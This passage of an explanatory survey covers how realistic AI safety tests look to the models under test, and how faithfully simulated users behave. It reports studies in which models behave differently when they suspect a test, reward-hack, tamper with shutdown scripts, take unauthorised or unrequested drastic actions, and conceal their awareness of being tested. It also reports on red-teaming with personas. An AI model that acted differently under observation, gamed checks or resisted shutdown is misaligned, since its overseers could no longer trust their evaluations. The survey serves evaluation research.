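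Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute measured how realistic a simulated setting looks, separately from the tasks. They had a language model summarise the tasks from real sessions in which their own staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They then ran the same tasks in a simulated version of Claude Code built on Petri, the tool in which an auditor model plays the user and invents the surroundings, and asked models to pick which of two transcripts came from an evaluation. The best model, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

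The same staging was much less convincing when the tasks gave the target a chance to sabotage safety research. Every model tested rated those transcripts as more test-like than transcripts of real use, and often cited the high stakes as a reason. Better staging can't remove that cue. If the bank had the ex-partner ask for his own balance, the conversation would look ordinary, but the assistant would have nothing to refuse.

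Souly and colleagues argue that task-driven suspicion need not invalidate a test. If real callers make the same request, the assistant will be just as suspicious of them, so the test will still represent real use. There is some evidence that real requests do raise suspicion. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave two Claude models harmful requests from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and the models mentioned a possible test in about 1% of their responses. In the sabotage scenarios, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test 36.3% of the time when it could reason first. The tasks were too different for a close comparison, but the argument holds only to the extent that real users raise the same suspicion as simulated ones.

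### Petri 2.0's realism classifier

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adopts this distinction and tries to remove only the environment-driven cues. A classifier, which is a language model with instructions about realism, checks each message or tool result before the auditor sends it to the target. If it looks too implausible, the classifier sends it back for a rewrite. The classifier has to leave task-driven cues alone, but the boundary between the two kinds of cue is often unclear, so it sometimes flags too much or too little.

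Anthropic's researchers also rewrote many of the seed instructions by hand. They added specific names and background, so the auditor had less to invent, and removed wording that implied a lack of oversight. They moved opportunities for bad behaviour to later in the conversation and made them less obvious.

The trial used ten target models, two auditors and three judges. On Claude models, the median relative drops in verbalised awareness were:

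| Change | Drop |
|---|---|
| Rewritten seeds only | 21.7% |
| Classifier only | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

A relative drop of 47.3% would take a rate of 20% down to 10.5%. If the two changes worked independently, their combined drop would be 1 − (0.783 × 0.628), or about 51%. The measured drop is close to this, which suggests that the two changes mostly removed different cues. But the researchers had refined both changes by checking what the targets said about being in a test. They expected unspoken awareness to fall too, though they had no concrete evidence of how much.

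The rate of misbehaviour stayed about the same for most targets. Several took less unprompted initiative, and the transcripts suggested that some targets had missed the opportunity, which now came later and among routine material. If a target never opens the incriminating file, its inaction doesn't show that it decided against acting. The bank would have the same problem if it hid a warning about the ex-partner among forty account notes. Its judge would need to record whether the assistant had read the warning, as well as whether it revealed the balance.

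### The realism win rate

A realism win rate measures how often a judge mistakes a test for real use. The judge sees one test transcript and one real transcript and has to pick the real one. Testers repeat this with many real transcripts and calculate

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge picks the test as real / all pairs.

A rate of 0% means the judge spots the test every time. A judge that can't tell the difference and has no other bias would produce a rate of 50%.

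Kissane and colleagues used this measure to see whether an auditor does better with real materials than with invented ones. They gave Petri's auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The audits tested for reward hacking, in which a model meets the success criterion without doing the work. In each of five scenarios, the auditor asked the target to repair a program without changing its tests, one of which was impossible to pass honestly. Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, target and judge. The researchers ran ten audits per scenario and compared each with 25 of the first author's Claude Code sessions.

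The average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. When the judge spotted a test, it was much less likely to cite an environment that looked too clean. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor has more to keep track of in a larger codebase.

Sonnet 4.5's rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. Perhaps it behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, or perhaps the audits were still not realistic enough to change its behaviour. Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested. There were also only 50 audits in each condition, so the difference between two rates near 25% has a standard error of almost 9 percentage points, and a real change of 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

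With real materials alone, the win rate stayed near 0% in a more dramatic scenario, in which the target learns that a newer model will replace it and has the chance to tamper with the shutdown script. Rewriting the seed raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the rewritten seed raised it only to 19.3%. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with each other, it tended to pick the ones with harmful subjects as the tests.

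### Realistic messages in an unrealistic conversation

The bank's assistant mostly receives customers' messages, and real codebases don't make those any more convincing. When testing for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a file of real user messages for inspiration, but it did not help much.

A more ambitious attempt used the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which continues text and has not been trained as an assistant. Given many real WildChat messages paired with descriptions, the model could write a new message to fit a description. Petri's auditor used it as a tool in five sycophancy scenarios. The win rate for the user's first message rose from 23% to 47%, but the win rate for whole conversations did not improve.

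The judge's reasoning helps to explain the difference. With the tool, the judge cited unrealistic user behaviour as a giveaway in 7% of cases, down from 21%. It still cited the harmful subject and a story that developed too neatly. The harmful subject is a task-driven cue, but the neat story comes from the simulation. A real customer under a scammer's influence might repeat herself, lose her card reader and ask about something else, while a simulated one shows each warning sign in order. Each of the simulated customer's messages could pass a check on its own. The judge rarely mentioned a neat story when it mistook a real conversation for a test, so the neat story is a promising fault to fix.

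### Using the target to improve the test

Ahlqvist and colleagues spend more computation on each of the auditor's messages and use copies of the target to improve them. They call the method critique refinement:

1. The auditor drafts its next message or tool result.
2. A copy of the target explains how to make the draft look more like real use.
3. The auditor rewrites the draft.
4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions and picks the more realistic one.

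The main experiment used 149 seeds. The auditor wrote four drafts, refined each twice and entered the results in a knockout contest. Each target judged its own audits against real transcripts.

| Target | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate, critique refinement | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
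| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The method helped with every target, but Opus 4.8 still recognised the test in 93% of pairs. Testers could instead use a similar amount of computation to run longer audits with more attempts. On a smaller set of seeds, the most realistic of those attempts reached 18% on Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28% for critique refinement. However, the worst behaviour in these attempts was more concerning, so testers who only want to find failures may do better with this approach.

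The changes in behaviour are hard to attribute to awareness of being tested, because the tests also changed. The realistic audits were longer, more gradual and less blunt for every target. In them, Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm that arose within routine work, whereas in the standard audits the harm was explicit and the model refused. GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour in the standard audits came largely from drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took those steps when wrongdoing was documented, it had been bluntly ordered to stand down and it had nobody to contact. The realistic audits never combined all three conditions.

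Some audits also drifted from their purpose. On a scale from 0 to 1, adherence to the seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5, with smaller losses for the other targets. GPT-5.5 considered the seed's goal in only 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Win rates still improved on the seeds where adherence was maintained. A bank using this method should check that the ex-partner still asks for the balance after the rewriting.

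The researchers' other technique, called DISH, runs the target inside real coding software, which supplies the genuine system prompt and tools. It raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for the other three targets were not statistically significant. The bank could similarly test through its actual assistant software, with invented accounts, instead of letting a model write the system prompt.

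### Starting from a real conversation

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut a real coding session partway through and let an auditor continue it. They tested whether three models would go beyond a user's instructions, for example by using a colleague's login. They used each of 100 sessions with three scenarios and all three models, for a total of 900 audits.

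Lim and Neo measured realism on 90 of the continued conversations, drawn from ten sessions. These had a win rate of 42%, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for comparable audits written from scratch. A scan of the 900 audits found no target that stated outright that it was in a test, and five that raised the possibility. The same scan flagged one of the 100 original sessions.

The judge saw the real opening along with the continuation, which lasted at most three exchanges. A long real opening could therefore make a fairly artificial continuation hard to notice. Differences between sessions explained 92% of the variation in the audits' win rates, as would be expected if the judge was reacting mostly to the opening. The target sees the same opening, so the method may still reduce its suspicion.

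A bank with permission to use its customers' conversations could try this, but it would give up some control over the pairs, because the opening already determines who the customer is and why they made contact. The testers could not, for example, put the ex-partner into a conversation that a student began.

### Environment blueprints

Petri's auditor invents the details as it goes, so two tests from the same short seed can differ a good deal. An environment blueprint specifies the files, tools and people in advance.

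In one pipeline, three language models suggest situations where a particular kind of harm could occur. One of them then writes a one- or two-page story about each situation, covering the setting, the work and the oversight in place. The next stage turns the story into a blueprint with a system prompt, tools, file descriptions and instructions for the auditor. A reviewing model checks the story for coherence and realism, then the blueprint for completeness.

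A trial on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview compared blueprints with short seeds in 16 coding scenarios, running each scenario five times with each method. The target clearly said it was in a test in three of the 80 audits with short seeds and in none of the 80 with blueprints. This is weak evidence that blueprints make audits more realistic, because if both methods were equally likely to produce such remarks, all three would come from short-seed audits about 12% of the time. The trial did not measure a realism win rate.

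The gain in consistency was clearer. The five repeats from a blueprint had the same arrangement of files, similar contents and a consistent user, whereas even the type of task could change between repeats from a short seed. The bank could use a blueprint to keep the account record, the tools and the system prompt the same while changing only the persona. If the assistant then treated the carer and the ex-partner differently, the testers could rule out a difference in the invented account as the cause.

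### How far to trust the win rate

The realism win rate depends partly on which transcript the judge reads first. In an experiment with ten simulated and ten real transcripts, judges were more likely to accept a simulated one as real when it came second. The difference was 30 to 43 percentage points for Sonnet 4.5 and 7 to 9 for Opus 4.5. Suppose a judge accepts the bank's tests as real 20% of the time when they come first and 56% when they come second. The win rate would be 38% if each pair were shown in both orders, but 56% if the test always came second.

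Even with the order balanced, the results depended on whether the judges saw transcripts side by side or alone. When the same judges rated each transcript alone from 0 to 10, every simulated transcript had a lower average score than every real one. Those scores imply a win rate of 0%, compared with 28% to 45% with Sonnet 4.5 and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5 in the balanced comparisons. Solo ratings are closer to deployment, where a target sees only one conversation. But Kissane and colleagues found that in solo ratings, Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real conversations as tests.

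A test can also look realistic because the judge is weak. In another of Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, each target again judged its own audits, and standard Petri had a win rate of 66% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3% with Opus 4.7. Haiku usually preferred the simulated transcripts to the real ones. The same auditor model ran both sets of audits, so the gap is probably due much more to the judges than to the realism of the tests.

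The choice of real transcripts matters too, because if the bank compares its scam calls with ordinary questions about fees, a judge can pick out the scam by its subject alone. Lim and Neo's original sessions provide a useful control. They were real but won only 43% of their comparisons, so the continued conversations needed to match 43%, not 50%.

These faults distort a comparison between two methods less than they distort either figure alone, if the judge, the real transcripts and the order stay the same. The rise from 4.6% to 32.8% is therefore better evidence that real materials make tests look more realistic than that Sonnet 4.5 would mistake a third of such tests for real use.

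### Does awareness hide failures or cause them?

Making a test more realistic should make its result more trustworthy, but researchers have found failure rates moving in both directions.

Several findings suggest that a model's awareness of being tested hides its failures. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which misbehaviour reliably increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar result for Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. But suppressing features can have side effects, so some of the extra misbehaviour may have another cause.

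Google DeepMind's interpretability team used a judge model to read Gemini's reasoning in three sets of artificial scenarios and classify what Gemini took each situation to be. Gemini acted unethically less often than usual when it took the scenario for a trap or a safety test, but more often when it took it for a puzzle to solve or a simulation without consequences. The team concludes that the failure rate in such scenarios is often neither an upper nor a lower bound on the rate in real use.

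That result is a correlation, but *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports an experiment on the cause. Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a request as a test of its abilities than when its reasoning described the request as a test of its limits. The researchers then inserted such statements into reasoning that had not mentioned a test, and 10 of the 11 statements moved compliance in the predicted direction.

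The UK AI Security Institute had the same problem in its cybersecurity tests. GPT-6 Astra often reasoned that parts of its environment were simulated, and *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) concludes that this may have contributed to some of its unauthorised actions. The researchers could not say how much, because the model may have been using this reasoning as an excuse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) distinguishes between a target that believes its surroundings are simulated, which may misbehave more than it would in real use, and one that recognises an alignment test, which may misbehave less.

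A third set of results shows little effect in either direction. In experiments on eight openly available models and four benchmarks, adding a remark about being tested changed almost nothing when it came a third of the way through the reasoning. Adding it at the very start had more effect, moving answers to political questions 11.3 percentage points towards neutrality. The models may usually settle on an answer before they mention a test. Ram Bharadwaj describes work by the UK AI Security Institute and the interpretability company Goodfire that instead concluded such remarks go with inflated safety scores.

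Suppose the bank's assistant treats its test conversations in three ways and every real conversation as real. The same assistant could then produce conflicting results.

| How the assistant treats the conversation | Tests | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a real customer | 60 | 20% | 12 |
| As a safety test | 25 | 4% | 1 |
| As a game or simulation | 15 | 60% | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 22% | 22 |

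The overall rate of 22% is close to the true 20%, but only because two errors nearly cancel out. If better staging made the 15 "games" look real, they would produce 3 failures instead of 9, and the overall rate would fall to 16%. If it made the 25 "safety tests" look real instead, they would produce 5 failures instead of 1, and the rate would rise to 26%. Either change would reduce awareness but move the measured rate further from the true 20%.

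The bank can therefore learn more if the judge records what the assistant took each conversation to be and the bank reports a failure rate for each group. The largest group will probably be the conversations in which the assistant doesn't mention a test, and the bank can't assume that the assistant believed all of those were real. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a certain coding style more often in tests than in real use. They then resampled one model's reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained, and the model still used the style 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model, the gap was 65 points.

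## Whether the simulated user stays in character

The language model simulating the bank's customer may not behave like a customer, even when the bank's assistant treats the test as a real conversation. Fidelity is how closely the simulator's behaviour matches the persona, or the real people the persona represents. A simulator can follow its persona's description perfectly and still behave unlike anyone who would contact the bank.

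### Following a description and resembling real people

Suppose the bank describes its phone-only retiree as polite, patient and unsure of technology. The simulator shows all three traits. It apologises for being hopeless with computers, gives the retiree's full name, account number and the date and amount of the payment that worries him, and thanks the assistant for its time. A real customer like him might say only that something is wrong with his money, read out the sort code when asked for the account number, and agree to a step he hasn't understood. Because the simulated retiree supplies everything in one message, the test can't show whether the assistant would skip a check when the facts come slowly and out of order.

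A judge can check whether a simulator follows its description by reading only the description and the transcript. Testers can check whether it resembles real people only if they know what real people do in the same situation. They can then use total variation distance to compare the share of simulated people who take each action with the share of real people who do.

Suppose a bank's assistant warns scam victims about a transfer, and 40% of real victims stop, 40% insist on going ahead and 20% leave to try another way. A persona described as trusting and frightened could plausibly do any of these. If the simulated victim always stops, it is in character every time, but the distance between the simulated and real distributions of responses is 60 percentage points, and the bank never learns what its assistant does when a customer insists.

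Developers often check simulated users only against their persona descriptions. *PersonaEval* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates software for testing surveys, chatbots and websites with simulated users. In the demonstration, people rated how consistent each interaction was with its persona. The ratings were high, but the researchers left comparison with real users to future work.

### The Replika study

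*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) used simulated people to test Replika, an app whose users befriend or date a chatbot. The personas came from five groups that earlier research had identified as high-risk: people with depression, generalised anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or an eating disorder, and incels (members of a misogynistic online community). There were nine personas, a man and a woman for each condition and one male incel. Three language models wrote candidate descriptions, and a clinical psychologist picked the best one for each persona.

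GPT-4o wrote five universal scenarios, such as sharing financial details, and four more for each of the five persona types, for a total of 25. Each persona went through the five universal scenarios and the four for its type, so the study ran 81 of the 225 possible pairs.

Juneja and Lomidze chose Gemini 2.5 Flash from seven models to play all the personas because it kept to the descriptions and rarely broke off to refuse or recommend a helpline. Each persona first spent about 40 exchanges getting to know Replika, because companion apps often behave differently on new accounts. It then went through its own four scenarios, followed by the universal ones. The whole study produced 1,674 exchanges, each with one message from the persona and one reply.

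#### The turn-by-turn check

A second module, the Persona Adherence and Consistency Evaluator (PACE), checked every message before Replika received it:

1. The simulator drafts a message.
2. PACE scores the draft from 0 to 1 for how well it matches the persona's voice, stays on the scenario and follows from the recent conversation.
3. If the score is at least 0.8, the software sends the message.
4. If the score is lower, PACE writes three to six suggestions and the simulator tries again, up to three attempts in all.
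5. If no attempt reaches 0.8, the software sends the one with the highest score.

PACE sent back 25.5% of the drafts. To validate it, two researchers rated 100 messages from across the range of scores. PACE's decisions matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.91 to 0.96, depending on how strictly the researchers defined an acceptable message. F1 is 1 when a classifier accepts every acceptable message and nothing else, but it measures less well how often PACE stopped unacceptable messages. PACE accepted 10 of the 26 messages that were unacceptable under the strict definition, which required both raters to approve, and 3 of the 19 that were unacceptable under the looser one.

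PACE and the simulator also run on the same model, so they may make the same mistakes about how a depressed person talks. In one published example, the depressed persona repeats that it needs nobody but Replika. PACE scores the draft 0.65 and prompts for a new thought, although repetitive thinking is common in depression. In another, the incel persona keeps ranting about the system instead of discussing some private messages he has found. PACE scores that draft 0.30 and returns him to the messages over two more attempts. These corrections keep the test on its subject, but they also remove some of the repetition and wandering of real conversation. Judges in the realism experiments cited overly neat story development as a sign of a test, and a check like this could make that problem worse.

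#### Depressed personas that score as depressed

Juneja and Lomidze also had the simulator fill in standard questionnaires as each persona.

| Persona type | Questionnaire range | Cut-off | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0–63 | 20 | 24 and 46 |
| Generalised anxiety | 0–21 | 10 | 20 and 20 |
| PTSD | 0–80 | 33 | 77 and 72 |
| Eating disorder | 0–78 | 20 | 55.2 and 58.8 |

The incel persona scored 92.2% on measures of sexism and hypermasculinity, against a threshold of 75%.

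The strength of this evidence depends on how likely a high score would be if the simulator could do nothing except repeat its description:

likelihood ratio = P(high score | behaves like a depressed person) / P(high score | only repeats the description).

A description of a depressed person mentions low mood and hopelessness, and the questionnaire asks about both. A high score is therefore almost certain whether the simulator represents depression realistically or only repeats its description, so the score barely distinguishes the two cases. A low score would have been more informative, because it would have shown that the simulator ignored its instructions. Juneja and Lomidze call the exercise a "sanity check", which is fair, but they also say it confirms construct validity, meaning that the personas represent the conditions. Confirming that would require a comparison with how people with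 depression talk to a companion app.

Both anxiety personas score one point below the maximum, and the PTSD personas score at least 90% of theirs. Patients can score anywhere above the cut-off, so the study provides little evidence about how Replika treats someone with a milder condition.

#### What Replika did

GPT-5 labelled each reply as harmful or not, and Juneja and Lomidze report an overall harm rate of 15.2%, though their figures for the separate persona types add up to about 14.2%. Both rates include the introductory chat, which had almost no harmful replies. In the scenarios alone, the rate was about 18%.

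The worst rate was 62.5%, in two of the eating-disorder scenarios, one about extreme exercise after eating and the other about feeling judged for not eating. Replika often praised the persona's self-control or promised to support a harmful plan. About 91% of all its replies were supportive or echoed what the persona had said. When the persona had just said it intended to do something risky, 71.8% of such replies were harmful.

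The published percentages are consistent with 16 exchanges per pair, which makes it possible to separate each persona type's own scenarios from everything else.

| Persona type | Harmful replies in its own scenarios | Harmful replies in universal scenarios and introductory chat |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder | 72 of 128 (56%) | 27 of 244 (11%) |
| PTSD | 29 of 128 (23%) | 25 of 244 (10%) |
| Depression | 19 of 128 (15%) | 24 of 244 (10%) |
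| Generalised anxiety | 0 of 128 (0%) | 27 of 244 (11%) |
| Incel | 10 of 64 (16%) | 4 of 122 (3%) |

The four clinical types had very different rates in scenarios about their own condition but nearly the same rate in other scenarios. The high rate for eating disorders therefore seems to come from what those personas talked about, and Replika may be no more dangerous to them than to the other types on other subjects. Replika may treat all four types alike, or Gemini may have played them much the same way once the conversation moved away from their condition. Running some of the 144 missing pairs, such as an anxious persona in an eating-disorder scenario, would help separate the effect of the persona from that of the scenario.

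Replika sent these replies, so a reply that endorses skipping meals is a failure however well Gemini played the part. The 62.5% rate is much less certain, because it represents 20 of 32 replies, all from two conversations, and real people with eating disorders may be less direct about their plans. GPT-5's labels add more uncertainty. They matched human labels on 86.8% of 250 exchanges, but if 15.2% of those replies were harmful, labeling every reply harmless would have matched them on 84.8%.

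Juneja and Lomidze repeated the study on Character.ai, another companion app, with the same personas and scenarios, and found a harm rate of 35.7%. Because they used the same simulator on both apps, comparing the two rates is more informative than either rate alone, although the Character.ai result also depends on the two characters they chose to talk to.

### Acting on a trait that nobody mentions

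A questionnaire asks about a trait directly. In a red-teaming conversation, the simulator has to act on it unprompted. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPersonaBench*, test this with 2,460 tasks covering 867 traits. The model receives a profile with hundreds of details and then an everyday errand that never names the trait being tested. For a vegan persona, the same errand appears in four forms:

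| Kind of interaction | Task | The model passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Choose between plant-based and meat dishes in three questions | All three choices are plant-based |
| Chat | Ask an assistant for dinner ideas, while it keeps suggesting animal products | The persona turns them all down |
| Website | Order a meal from a mock restaurant | Everything in the order is plant-based |
| Desktop app | Order by reading the screen and clicking | Everything in the order is plant-based |

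Software checks most of the results by inspecting what the model chose, so the results depend little on a judge. Of the 20 models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with full adherence on 84.7% of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 82.9% and GPT-6 Astra 82.1%. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored lowest, at 50.5%.

Models were less reliable when they had to keep the same trait in all four forms. Huang and colleagues measured this for six OpenAI models on 140 scenarios, and the share that passed every form ranged from 37.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 64.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Some drop is inevitable, because four chances to fail are worse than one. Astra passed 85.0% of these scenarios as surveys, 85.7% as chats, 89.3% on websites and 80.0% in apps. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed all four forms in

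0.850 × 0.857 × 0.893 × 0.800 ≈ 52%

of scenarios. The actual 64.3% is higher, so its failures tended to fall on the same scenarios. Chance also plays a part. When the researchers ran two of the models three times on the same tasks, pairs of runs gave the same verdict only 74% to 92% of the time.

Models sometimes failed scenarios in the app after passing them as surveys. This happened in 14.3% of the scenarios for Astra and 30.8% for Luna. The Replika questionnaires are therefore even weaker evidence, because a simulator may answer a questionnaire like a depressed person but not act like one.

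The chat results matter most for red-teaming, because a target often challenges what the user says. Chat was the hardest form for 15 of the 20 models, and the weaker models' scores fell the most. In the matched scenarios, however, Astra did as well in chat as on the survey. A weak simulator playing the scam victim may drop her belief in the scammer as soon as the assistant questions it, and the judge then records a pass that the assistant didn't earn.

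A simulated user can also break character by showing more ability than its persona should have. Huang and colleagues give the example of a primary-school pupil who spontaneously solves a problem with formal algebra. Similarly, the bank's confused retiree might correctly diagnose a fault in the app. If the assistant then reveals too much technical detail, the failure is real, but the bank would be wrong to list it as a danger to confused retirees. Before attributing a failure to a persona, testers should check that the relevant trait appears in the transcript.

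AgentPersonaBench measures how well a model follows its persona description, but following it too closely can make the simulated user less realistic. A real vegan may eat a slice of birthday cake without asking about the butter, but a simulator that did the same would score lower. More than half the tasks concern interests such as food, sport and media, and the published results do not show whether a model can sustain an attacker's patience or a victim's fear.

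### Comparing simulated users with real ones

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users' conversations with real ones. The researchers collected about 1,000 real conversations in which someone worked with a chatbot on a single task, such as planning a trip or writing a job application, and gave the same tasks to seven kinds of simulated user.

One simulator, UserLM, was trained on real users' messages. The other six came from three ordinary models, each tried with a generic persona ("a human user") and a scenario-specific one, such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes for a conversation about managing diabetes. The difference scores in the table are total variation distances from real users, so lower is better.

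| Simulator | Words per conversation | Difference in personal details | Difference in feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | | |
| UserLM | 90 | 22.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, generic | 418 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, scenario-specific | 524 | 77.7 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 58.0 | 27.5 |
| GPT-5.2, scenario-specific | 2,102 | 91.5 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 57.9 | 27.6 |
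| Gemma 3, scenario-specific | 412 | 89.0 | 25.4 |

Simulated users generally wrote more than real ones, made fewer mistakes and praised the chatbot more. They also revealed more about their relationships, past and plans. Scenario-specific personas made this worse with all three models, probably because models tend to repeat the life story they are given. But these personas also brought the number of turns closer to the real figure and slightly improved the match in emotions. UserLM came closest to real users on most measures, but some of the real conversations came from a collection used to train it.

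The extra detail can hide failures or create them. If a simulated carer in the bank's test explains at once that she holds a power of attorney, the bank won't find out whether the assistant would have asked. If she volunteers her father's card number, the assistant may mishandle information that a real carer would never have typed. That failure is worth fixing, but testers should repeat the conversation without the unprompted detail before deciding how urgent it is. The comparison applies to ordinary users, since the researchers used a non-toxic subset of one of their two sources. Attackers may differ from their simulated versions in other ways.

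People and models also behave differently when given the same instructions. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 paid participants play airline and shop customers in 165 tasks normally given to a simulator. They scored 31 simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely their behaviour, results and ratings matched the participants'. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulators gave complete information early and, when the agent made mistakes, changed course without complaining. The researchers call this an "easy mode" that made the agent succeed more often than it did with people. The participants were also acting, so customers with their own money at stake might be even more difficult.

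A failure with such an easy customer is fairly strong evidence of a problem, but a pass is weaker evidence that the assistant would cope with someone vague or annoyed. The size of the error also depends on which model simulates the user. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that switching the simulator from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 changed the same agent's success rate by almost nine percentage points.

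One remedy is to make the simulated person hold something back. In *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional companions, the simulator has three levels of disclosure behind five gates, and the companion opens each gate by showing genuine empathy. If the companion lectures or rushes the person, the simulator withdraws quickly and takes longer to open up again. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) argues that without such a mechanism, testers can't distinguish a companion that asks many questions from one that makes people willing to talk. The Replika personas, by contrast, raised their scenario's subject regardless of how Replika had behaved. In the bank example, a carer simulated with gates would mention her power of attorney only if the assistant asked about her authority. The gates are still rules that someone wrote, and testers would need real conversations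 to know whether people open up at the same points.

### Careless people and careful models

Many of the failures a bank worries about begin with a customer's bad decision, such as giving a stranger a security code. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make such decisions the way people do, using 30 tests built from 15 published studies of human subjects. Some tests compare attitudes, some compare behaviour in two versions of a situation, and the rest check whether related answers correlate as they do in people. Average scores across all 30 tests ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100 for 12 models. Larger models were not reliably better, and GPT-4.1 scored about 10 points lower than its smaller version, GPT-4.1 Mini.

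The simulated people often applied security rules more strictly than real people do. In one of the original experiments, participants disclosed more sensitive information when they had explicit control over its publication, but some of the simulated groups disclosed less.

How the researchers wrote the personas made a large difference. One test examined whether a visible link to a privacy policy makes people more willing to give their real details. Personas with a general description of their attitude to privacy almost all gave false details, with or without the link. When the description was specific to the scenario, all 100 gave false details without the link and only 21 with it. Scenario-specific descriptions produced the best average score on behaviour, about two points ahead of the next-best kind of persona, but the worst on attitudes, about 17 points behind the best kind. Asked whether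 they shred personal documents, 754 of 759 scenario-specific personas gave the highest possible answer, and only one mentioned not having a shredder. Of the personas with a general description, 461 gave the highest answer and 125 mentioned such practical obstacles.

The behaviour scores need careful reading. They depend on r, the rate of a behaviour in one version of the situation divided by its rate in the other. When the effect goes in the right direction,

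score = 50 + 50 × ln(r) / ln(100), up to a maximum of 100.

A simulator scores 50 if its simulated people act the same in both versions. If 70% disclose something in one version and 50% in the other, the score is about 54, even if real people disclose at exactly those rates. A hundredfold difference scores 100. The formula therefore rewards large effects whether or not real people show them, and a score above 95 doesn't mean the model predicts how many people will be careless.

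Li and colleagues conclude that simulated users may be believable enough to suggest possible failures, but they urge caution in using them for adversarial testing and advise against relying on them for numerical estimates. At the bank, an overcautious simulator might never give away the security code, so testers wouldn't see how the assistant responds to a customer who has. Testers can instead write the mistake into the scenario by having the customer contact the bank ten minutes after giving out her code. A failure in that test shows what the assistant does after the mistake, but the bank's fraud records are a better source for how often customers make it.

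### Catching a simulator that goes wrong

A measure of fidelity is useful only if it drops when the simulator is faulty. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested this by deliberately adding faults to a simulator. They took real sessions in which people had worked with an AI agent on products such as web apps and games, and replayed them with the simulator in place of the person. In each faulty version, they changed one thing, such as the person's goal or writing style, or told the simulator to approve broken work.

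Of four existing sets of measures, two detected six of the ten faults, one detected five and one detected none. Some scores even rose when the simulated user approved broken work. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they designed both the faults and the measures, and they counted a fault as detected if any one measure showed a reliable average drop.

Spotting a single bad conversation is harder. For five faults that affect individual conversations, the best measure tested scored a sound conversation higher than a faulty one only 62% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. A filter strict enough to let through 5% of the faulty conversations would keep only 10% of the sound ones.

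Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then compared six simulators on how well they ranked agents, reproduced the behaviour of users as a group and preserved each user's goals and character. None was best at all three, and the one that ranked agents most accurately was not the most faithful to individual users. The bank might therefore reasonably use one simulator to choose between two assistants and another to investigate how an assistant treats carers.

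With automatic filters this weak, people still have to read transcripts. The bank would need to read a random sample of passes as well as the failures, because a simulated scam victim who too readily heeds the first warning produces a pass.

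## What personas add to the search for attacks

Some researchers use personas to help an automated search find attacks. They claim that a persona leads the search to failures that a list of risk categories (kinds of harm) and attack styles (also called attack strategies) would miss. A persona can be useful for this even if it resembles no real person, whereas a bank that wants to know how its assistant treats retirees needs a simulator that behaves like a retiree.

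The ex-partner in the bank example shows how this could happen. A search that combines "another person's balance" with "false authority" produces a caller who pretends to be the account holder. Without a persona, the attacking model may write a caller who doesn't know the answer to the security question. The ex-partner knows it, so the same combination succeeds. But the testers might also have found this failure by running the plain combination more often, or by adding "knows the security answer" to their list. To support the claim, a search with personas has to find failures that an equally long search without them misses. A higher attack success rate is weaker evidence, since 40 successes could all exploit the same missing check.

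### Quality-diversity search

A search that only rewards success tends to find one attack that works and then produce variations of it. Quality-diversity search looks for the best attack of each kind instead. It stores attacks in an archive, a grid with one cell for each combination of features. For each cell z, the aim is to find

x*(z) = argmax f(x), over all attacks x with d(x) = z,

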